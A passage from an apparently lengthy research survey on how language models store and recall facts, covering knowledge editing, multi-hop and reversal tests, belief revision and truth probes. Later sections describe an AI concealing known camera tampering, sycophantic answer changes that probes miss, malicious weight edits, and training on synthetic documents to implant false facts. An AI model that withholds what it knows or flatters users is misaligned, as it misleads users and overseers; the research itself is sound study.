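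One of Hochman and colleagues' own experiments suggests a way to repair the explanation. When they replaced Merkel's vectors with Gates's from the layer just after the end of a path upwards, the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. So the vectors at the name need no further processing, but the rest of the model still needs to read them. An edit at layer 20 can change them before later attention reads them. On this version of the explanation, an edit has to interfere with the vector at the subject's name, and an edit to nearly any MLP layer can do that while there is still attention above it. This fits the failure at the last layer and is compatible with Makelov and colleagues' account of how a layer with no previous role can take part. A direct test would edit the same facts at layers on and off their paths.

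### What average tracing results still predict

Causal tracing identified the right token, the last one in the subject, and Hase and colleagues credit the method with revealing the role of MLP layers there.

The finding also carries over to masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several rounds and can use the text on both sides of a gap, so they might have recalled facts differently from GPT. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied two of these models, LLaDA and Dream. Tracing again picked out early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, although the effect was weaker and more spread out than in comparable ordinary models. Edits worked best at that token and much worse at tokens after the subject. Switching off groups of MLP layers gave nearly the same ranking of layers as tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95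 and 0.98, so tracing does seem to measure something real about recall.

The average tracing results were a less reliable guide to which layer to edit. The rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers well above those identified by tracing. Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by trying edits.

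Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to try editing each fact at each layer of three models. The best single layer for a whole dataset did almost as well as the best layer for each fact, scoring 98.7% compared with 100% on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where the scores were 82.6% and 89.0%, but the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 68.9%.

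This weakens the idea that each fact is stored in a particular place. If one layer is about right for editing nearly every fact, its success reflects how the model passes information along and is weak evidence of where any particular fact is stored. The best layer can vary more when edits are judged by a different standard. When *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* looked for the layer at which an English edit best matched the change needed in Hindi, no layer was best for more than 27 of 82 facts. Even choosing the layer separately for each fact removed only a small part of the mismatch.

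### What would support a storage claim

Facts may still have particular locations. To make a good case for one, researchers would need to show that it passes Elhelo and colleagues' tests of necessity and specificity, that the same interference elsewhere leaves the fact intact, and that the model normally uses the location whenever it needs the fact. Wang and Veitch suggest that the strictest standard would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary. That may be too strict for a model with backup copies of a fact, but a location should at least do better than a random one.

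In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Yanan Niu (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial knowledge graph, with and without a separate memory that the model could read several times while answering. In one design with a memory, a single part of the memory carried 93% to 98% of the weight when the model read a given fact. Interfering with other parts left the fact intact. The model also used the same part when the fact was one step in a longer question, such as one asking for the capital of the country where someone was born. Facts that shared a part could still disturb one another, so the separation wasn't perfect.

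Niu then edited single facts in all four designs, two with a memory and two without. The direct edits worked with or without a memory, so their success couldn't show which models had an addressable place for the fact. Two-step questions, whose answers depended on an edited fact, could show this. In the designs with a memory, between 71% and 96% of those answers changed correctly. In the plain transformer, the edited fact always changed, but at most 3% of the two-step answers did.

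## RippleEdits and what should follow from a changed fact

In Yanan Niu's plain transformer, answers that depended on an edited fact almost never changed with it. We can call this a failure only if we know which answers should change. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The tower is then in Italy and should no longer appear on a list of sights in Paris. Its height should stay the same. So should the local time at the tower, because Paris and Rome share a time zone. But some answers depend on how the tower came to be in Rome, and the triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) doesn't specify that.

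| Question | If someone moved the tower | If it had always been in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy |
| How tall is it? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
| Where did Gustave Eiffel's company build it? | Paris | Rome, if that company built it at all |
| What was the entrance to the 1889 World's Fair in Paris? | The Eiffel Tower | Something else |
| Which sights are near it? | Depends on the new site | Depends on the site |

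A Wikidata editor can change the tower's location without deciding which other facts should change as a result. The other statements stay as they are until someone edits them.

### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a test called RippleEdits. It covers facts up to two steps away from the edited one in Wikidata and has six criteria, most of which the tower can illustrate:

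1. Logical generalization: general rules should still hold. If the tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the tower is in Italy.
2. Compositionality I: the model should combine the new fact with facts about Rome, for instance to name the mayor of the tower's city.
3. Compositionality II: the model should also reach the new fact from another subject, as in a question about the city where Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower stands.
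4. Subject aliasing: "La Tour Eiffel" should be in Rome too.
5. Preservation: if a relation allows several objects, adding one should leave the others alone. After an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.
6. Relation specificity: unrelated properties, such as the tower's height, shouldn't change.

RippleEdits has three groups of edits, made up of 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects. These add up to 4,000, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000. Each edit has an average of 19 to 27 test questions, depending on the group.

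Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models ranging from GPT-2 XL to GPT-NeoX. They counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model already had the necessary facts. Average scores were still only 38% to 66%. The edited models scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting. They scored lower on logical generalization, especially for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the logical generalization score was 54.3% for random subjects and 22.0% for popular ones.

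They also left the weights alone and stated the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the random subjects, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with this method and 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3 reached 90.3% with the prompt method. So LLaMA could work out many of the consequences, but ROME's change to its weights didn't lead it to do so. When the prompt method failed, LLaMA usually gave an answer like "unknown", whereas ROME more often led to a wrong answer.

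Some of the expected consequences are open to doubt. In one of the paper's examples, changing the footballer Lionel Messi's team also changes his country of residence, which is likely but not certain. Another edit changes Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died centuries before he was born. This implies who his mother-in-law would be but leaves it unclear which century the couple lived in. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

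### Questions with several steps

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested only questions that chain facts together. One question is where the employer of the creator of WALL-E, the film character, has its headquarters. Before any edits, the answer is Emeryville in California, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits then make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should be Beijing.

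The researchers chose chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. Before editing, it answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. After ROME edits, it could recall 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%. The question scores are fairly generous, since a correct answer to any one of three wordings was enough.

Prompting GPT-J to write out the steps raised its score after ROME edits to 19.9%, but didn't help the unedited model. The unedited model may have learned some of the original answers directly from text, whereas no text in its training data connects WALL-E with Beijing. Writing "James Watt" also gives the model a new token to process from the first layer. If the model doesn't write the name, the edit may supply it only after the layers that could have retrieved Watt's employer.

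The order of the steps may matter too. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separately tests questions where the edited fact comes first and questions where it comes second. If it comes second, the question doesn't name the edited subject, so ROME's edit has no last token of that name to act on.

For a second dataset, Zhong and colleagues compared versions of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were changes in classification, so they selected relations likely to reflect real events, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, GPT-J reproduced all of the edited facts but answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions correctly.

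The paper's own method, MeLLo, keeps new facts as sentences outside the model. The model splits a question into parts and drafts an answer to each. A search program finds the most relevant stored sentence, and the model checks whether it contradicts the draft. With all the updates from the second dataset applied at once, GPT-J answered 30.7% of the questions correctly using MeLLo and none after MEMIT edits. The more capable GPT-3.5 reached 85.5% with MeLLo. Most of this improvement comes from giving the model a real knowledge base, where people can add or remove a fact without changing the model's weights.

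### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when a new question gave the description, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For other facts, where the name had come first in training, a prompt with the description made the right name no more probable than a random name.

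"The Reversal Curse" found a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and GPT-4 may sometimes have withheld information about private people.

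A triple store doesn't have this problem, because a query can leave either end of a triple blank. A symmetric relation such as "sibling" does require a second triple, a rule or a query that checks both directions. In a model like GPT-3, training makes later words more probable given earlier ones, which doesn't directly teach the model the reverse. Berglund and colleagues also found that such a model can reverse a statement in its prompt.

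The reversal curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

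Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME's edits also held in reverse. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". It also still gave Rome as the capital of Italy. The Ottawa answer is clearly a failure, but the Italy answer is not, because the edit didn't involve Italy. A triple store with the same change would list Rome as the capital of both countries.

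Their synonym test is easier to interpret. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". They also changed people's fields of work and tested whether their occupations changed to match, for example whether someone whose field was now linguistics became a linguist. ROME changed the original answer in at least 96% of cases across their datasets, but its symmetry and synonym scores were much lower. ROME ties each edit to the subject's name, so the edit may not take effect when the subject is called something else.

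### Free answers and repeated edits

Many tests of editing also help the model answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer "Horacio Coppola". Many tests use a procedure called teacher forcing. If the model starts with "Juan", the test substitutes "Horacio" before the model predicts the next token. The test also cuts the answer off at the correct length, which hides anything the model would have added.

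Yang and colleagues instead let models answer freely and used another language model to judge the answers. They collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their mistakes. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's score fell from 98.7% to 69.1%, and the score of WISE, a newer method, fell from 91.0% to 12.1%. Models edited with WISE often gave the right answer and then added wrong information. ROME did better on CounterFact, scoring 87.7% in free answers.

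Those results came from single edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise describes editors that do well under teacher forcing but much worse in free generation after large changes to the weights.

Some newer methods still work after more edits. *KLOD* (2026) reports free-generation tests on Llama 3 8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits. Several methods got at least 99.6% of the edited prompts right, but the best score on reworded prompts was 61.6%. General capability scores ranged from 25.5 to 60.8 for the edited models, compared with 62.1 for the original. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that tests of output don't show whether new knowledge has replaced the old. Most of this evidence comes from models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, so it is weaker evidence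 about the largest current models.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) investigated why editing does damage. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three circular orders and trained a small transformer on facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise from another. The model learned most of the facts, and a map of its activations showed the entities in a ring.

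They then used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with one further round the ring. This contradicted other facts that the edit did not change, such as which entity comes three places clockwise. When the new neighbour was one place away from the correct one, accuracy on a ring that the editor was supposed to protect fell by 1.9 percentage points. It fell by 66.7 points when the new neighbour was two places away, and by 75.4 points when it was four places away. The activations also lost their ring shape, a change the researchers call representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average.

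To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit:

R = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

Here D is the table of distances. Among the corrective edits, R explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. That fits the explanation that the distortion caused the loss but doesn't prove it.

They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B after 36 false edits to the order of the months, such as August coming eight months after January. The further the new answers were from the correct ones, the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. But 36 contradictory statements about twelve months are an unusually severe case, and Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits to ordinary facts.

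### Editing as belief revision

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers have taken on the old philosophical problem of belief revision, which is how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information. The problem has no settled solution. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and no accepted theory determines exactly how probable each possibility should become.

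This is one of twelve problems they describe. Another is that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" lacks context, because it comes with no source or explanation. They also question whether language models have the right kind of beliefs. If a model mainly imitates the people who wrote its training text, it's unclear whose belief an edit changes. If it is more like a database, its developers are responsible for keeping its contents consistent.

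To get a definite standard, they built a simplified world from Wikidata in which one fact makes another more likely. For example, a person's university affects their probable occupation:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

The sum runs over all universities. Suppose 60% of people from a new university are politicians, compared with 10% from the old one. If an edit makes the new university 95% probable and leaves 5% for the old one, the probability of being a politician should become

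0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575

They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on sentences from this world and edited it with a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited prompt. But when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model answered correctly only 1% of the time. It also assigned inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences, though it had done so before editing too.

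The standard is correct for their invented world, where the university alone determines how likely each occupation is, but it wouldn't always be correct for real people. Someone who had read many reliable accounts of a film producer's career wouldn't conclude that she was a politician just from learning that she had attended a different university. Hase and colleagues present the experiment as a simplified test and say that other Bayesian models could be reasonable standards.

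In the Eiffel Tower case, Doyle's truth maintenance system could withdraw "the tower is in France" if the only recorded reason for it was that the tower is in Paris. But it couldn't determine whether someone had moved the tower. Recording reasons helps to find conclusions to recheck, but it doesn't always determine what should replace them.

An edited language model lacks these records, and the old answer may remain in its weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to detect and undo malicious edits without the original weights. They split an edited matrix into rank-one parts and removed the largest, where they expected to find the edit. This restored the model's original answer in up to 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 80% for Llama 3 8B.

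### Moral judgements as triples

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied fact editors to moral judgements. They modelled their dataset on CounterFact but replaced (subject, relation, object) with (action, verb, judgment). One edit changes what "Cheating on an exam" illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They used GPT-4 to generate more than 1,200 such edits, divided among four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism.

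On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 1.00 on the edited sentences and 0.79 when the verb was different, but only 0.27 when the action was worded differently. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 1.00, 0.93 and 0.86 on the same tests. Ripa and Davies suggest that a model's moral reasoning may be more distributed than its factual knowledge. ROME's low score is weak evidence for this, because ROME used the words for the action as its subject, and the new wording removed them. ROME had similar trouble with "toothache" and "tooth pain".

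Actions also lack standard names like "Eiffel Tower", and describing an action differently can change its moral character. One suggested rewording of "cheating", "committing academic dishonesty", already contains the judgement that the edit is meant to replace, while "bending the rules during an exam" describes something milder.

Another problem with the triple format is that a new judgement need not contradict the old one. Confessing to a mistake, for example, can demonstrate both accountability and self-incrimination. One of the utilitarian edits changes the effect of funding wildlife conservation from "protects biodiversity" to "protects tourism", although it could do both. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their tests mostly cover simple paraphrases, while moral judgements often depend on context. A better test might vary the circumstances, for instance by asking whether the model would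 still excuse cheating if the cheating harmed another student.

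## The same fact asked in different formats

LAMA and its successors mostly changed the wording of a prompt, but the model always had to supply a missing word. Asking whether the statement "The capital of France is Paris" is true tests the same fact with a different task. In a knowledge base, both requests retrieve the same entry. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether language models have anything like that entry. They cite Edgar Codd's 1970 paper on relational databases to explain why a single source of truth matters. Two of the three authors, Amir Globerson and Mor Geva, had also worked on RippleEdits.

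### Six formats during training

The first experiment used OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 of these copies on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

They counted the model as knowing a fact in a format if the right answer's average probability, corrected for guessing, was above 0.6. With four options, that means an actual probability above 0.7. They counted the model as having learned a format once it knew at least 25% of the facts in it.

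If all the formats draw on one store, then

first step at which the model knows fact f in format t ≤ the later of (first step at which it knows f in any other format, step at which it learns format t)

Suppose the model can first complete a sentence with the capital of France at step 75,000 and learns to answer open questions at step 85,000. It should then be able to answer the open question about France by step 85,000. The last column gives the share of facts that met this deadline.

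| Format | Example | Model learned the format at | Facts on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? (two cities) | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
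| Verification | The capital city of France is Paris. True or false? | last stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

Overall, the fact missed its deadline in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format, and in 50.3% of pairs for the 32-billion-parameter version. A stricter cutoff of 0.8 hardly changed the result for the smaller model but lowered it to 33.5% for the larger one. Facts the model could already produce in any of the first three formats usually carried over better than facts it could only pick out from a list.

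That difference suggests the objection that a single store could also miss these deadlines, if it held some facts more firmly than others and if a fact could be recognized while still too weakly stored to be produced. The model would then pick a weakly stored capital from a list long before it could name that capital without one. It could also have "learned" open questions in general while three quarters of the facts were still too weakly stored for it to answer correctly.

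A second test by Elhelo and colleagues partly deals with this. If each fact had one strength and each format one level of difficulty, the log-probability of a right answer would be roughly the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. In the final model, departures from this sum accounted for 23% of the variance. But a probability can't exceed 1, so a fact whose probability is already near 1 in one format has little room to improve there, and this alone would produce some departure. The training study shows that a fact learned in one format often isn't available in another, but it is weaker evidence that the model stores the fact twice.

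### A separate set of components for each format

The second experiment looked inside four finished models, from 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a list with a 1 or a 0 for every MLP neuron and attention head, where 0 means "switch this off". They adapted the method from Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, who had searched GPT-2 for weights whose removal would suppress chosen facts. Training the mask minimizes

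L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + 10 × L(sparsity)

The first two terms favor a set of components if the model can't answer without it and if the set can restore the answer when the country's name is missing from the prompt. Specificity has two parts here: the tests shouldn't affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats. The sparsity term keeps the set small. The researchers trained the masks for each fact one format at a time, excluding components already chosen for earlier formats.

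The search found components specific to a fact in a given format. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off one format's components cut accuracy in that format by between 29% and 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the components' activations into the prompt with the missing name recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest model, switching off the components cut accuracy in the target format by between 10% and 93%, and accuracy on other formats and facts changed by at most 2%.

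Elhelo and colleagues argue that their results rule out a single store of facts with a separate reading mechanism for each format. If the model worked that way, damaging the mechanism for multiple choice would impair its answers about every fact in that format, and damaging a stored fact would impair its answers about that fact in every format. Damaging the components they found had neither effect.

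### Would the search succeed anyway?

Wang and Veitch showed that an optimized edit can work at a place with no special role. A similar doubt applies here, since an optimizer that searches for separate components may find them even in a network that mostly shares them. Suppose three neurons add to the score for "Paris", and the model answers "Paris" if their contributions total at least 5.

| Neuron | Open question | Multiple choice |
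|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

Switching off A leaves 3 for the open question, which is too little, and 5 for multiple choice, which is enough. Switching off B does the reverse. Suppose C responds only to the word "capital", so it still contributes 2 when "France" is missing. Copying in A then brings the open question up to 5 but multiple choice only to 3. A therefore passes all the tests as the component for open questions, and B passes them as the component for multiple choice, even though both neurons contribute in both formats and the formats differ only in how much each neuron contributes.

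Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others, so the components can't merely fit particular prompts. Their result is better than the one Chen and colleagues got with knowledge neurons, most of which appeared for only one wording.

They also repeated the search without barring components already used. The sets still hardly overlapped. For two formats of the same fact, shared neurons made up about 5% of the two sets combined, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. So the separation didn't come from the ban on reuse. But the search still included the specificity term, which penalizes choosing components that other formats need.

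Low overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that two searches were looking for different things. When Bayazit and colleagues searched GPT-2 small three times for the same knowledge, changing only the random seed, the results overlapped by about 3.7%. They masked individual weights in a much smaller model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but searches for the same knowledge can evidently return almost entirely different parts of a network.

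Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same problem in a task that doesn't involve facts. They had small models copy sequences of tokens and searched for the connections responsible, separately for common and rare tokens. The 75 sets of connections looked specialized, but those found for rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the sets gave at least 99% of the sets' performance. They conclude that researchers should test each set under every condition before inferring separate mechanisms. As a check on their tests, they also trained small models to use two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

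Elhelo and colleagues did test each set in every format, and the sets mostly failed to transfer. However, they had trained their masks not to transfer, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues had not. Redundancy isn't a safe assumption either, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable.

The most useful missing control, which Elhelo and colleagues suggest, is to exclude the components found for a fact in one format and search again in the same format. If the second search does as well as the first, we can learn little about formats from finding separate sets of components for two formats. One could also split the wordings of an open question into two arbitrary groups and look for components specific to each.

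### Reasoning draws on other formats

The best evidence that the components matter in ordinary use comes from an experiment with chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The masks had been trained only on direct answers, so the search did not favour a particular result in this experiment.

Elhelo and colleagues expected reasoning to help a model answer when the components for a question's format were switched off, by letting it recall the fact in another format. With landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, switching off a format's own components cut direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%. They also expected switching off another format's components to reduce accuracy more with reasoning than without it. Switching off the components of whichever other format had the largest effect cut direct accuracy by at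 most 8% and accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%.

Some of this extra harm may occur because longer reasoning gives a damaged model more chances to make mistakes. But the two results together fit the explanation well. A model asked to choose from a list may first write "The capital of France is Paris", which is a completion, and then find the matching option.

All of these results concern well-known facts. The mask experiment used only facts that the model could already recall in every format. For the three main models, there were between 17 and 51 such facts per model and relation. A fact that the model knows in only one format might be represented quite differently inside the model.

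### Answers a model recognizes but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied facts of that kind. They ask whether a model holds "hidden knowledge", meaning more factual knowledge than its outputs express. Their measure of knowledge depends on a way of scoring possible answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

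The study compared three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal one. The external scores were the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on the model's activations after it had read the question and a proposed answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

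One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, its "True" replies did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. In 1,000 attempts, Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses".

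The full study had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, taken from Wikidata triples. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model judged which were correct. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in the sampled answers.

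The probe can't have done this by favouring likely answers, since these were extremely unlikely. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score also raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer.

The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples while the external scores had no training. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. It requires all the wordings of a question too, and the study used one because sampling so many answers took a lot of compute.

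Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much information can be recovered from a model's output scores without a probe. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe still scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The model's output score for "yes" relative to "no" did so 89% of the time, though it never fell low enough to produce a "no". Moving the threshold by a single fitted number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

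Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That seems too strong for Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K depends only on how the answers rank, and a shift that raises every answer's score equally doesn't change their ranking. Villuri and colleagues also used artificial logic problems, which don't require the model to recall anything. They also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did, which is more worrying for the use of probes in general.

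Format may explain part of the gap. Among the external scores, the "True" replies did best for every model and relation, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing one. The probe also reads activations from a model that has been given an answer. Some of the knowledge that seems hidden behind the output may therefore be facts the model can recognize but not recall.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) interprets hidden knowledge in much this way, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to that point, either alone or followed by a question. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when asked ordinary questions. The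 passage may have provided clues, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

Rewording a question made no significant difference in the tests, which is a large change from BERT. Reversing a question did reduce recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when they were multiple choice, so the reversal curse may partly be a failure of recall. With reasoning, models such as GPT-5 recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly.

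*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) offers another way to test recall without a probe. It gives the model the first token of the right answer and checks whether the model can complete the answer, then compares the result with what happens when the model gets equally probable first tokens of wrong answers.

### What a model knows but doesn't say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses such knowledge in the context of AI alignment, using the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever had happened. The model might "know" about the tampering, because it has to work out what the cameras will record, but its predictions would show only happy people. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the model to report what it knows. Rewarding answers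 that human judges approve of may not work, because the model could learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This description requires fewer assumptions than a store of triples, since the model might represent the tampering in terms that match no English statement. Knowledge engineers had also tried to elicit what experts left unsaid, but there is no documented evidence that their work influenced ARC's. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits the goal to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers known to the model. At that time, ARC could describe a case in which each training strategy it had considered would fail.

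Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such knowledge without using human labels or the model's answers. They looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers. However, the direction may track some other property that flips with negation, such as whether most people would agree with the statement, which would be the wrong property to find in the camera example.

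The idea of a store behind the answers was useful because it gave researchers a reason to treat a model's output as only one sign of what the model knows, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that there is often more to find. But it also makes it easy to assume that a probe reads the same entry the model would use for everything else. Most truth probes read activations from true or false statements, which is close to the verification format. If Elhelo and colleagues are right, a model may recognize a statement as true with components that play little part when it answers an open question. Finding a fact with a probe in one format therefore doesn't show that the fact is available in another, and the model may still have a fact that the probe misses.

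Tests of whether truth probes carry over to new material have had mixed results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 probes against classifiers that saw only the words. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, while the word-only classifiers scored 0.49, about the level of guessing. But when a probe trained on "larger than" statements was tested on "smaller than" statements, it scored 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter model and only 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter one, where it got nearly everything backwards.

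Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal within one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" worked almost perfectly from layer 4. When the statements contained "not", the same probes classified nearly all of them backwards in layers 4 to 10, and worked only in the middle layers. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities on a list are in a given country, a usable direction first appeared in much later layers. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction.

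For alignment, the most important failures concern lying. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they did little better than guessing when the model changed an earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, which is a fairly simple case of output that doesn't match the model's knowledge.

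A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so a general direction did exist, despite the failure to carry over. Finding it required labelled examples of the lying, which nobody would have for a kind of deception they hadn't noticed yet. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the directions they had found, directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may therefore meet only the first of Smith's two conditions for a representation of knowledge. An observer can read it as "this is true", but the model may not use it when it answers.

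## Implanting false facts by training on synthetic documents

A language model edited to change one fact still tends to give old answers to questions that depend on that fact. Retraining the model on corrected text would avoid this but takes far too much compute. Synthetic document finetuning approximates retraining with much less compute. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, then train a finished model on them as if they were more of its original training text.

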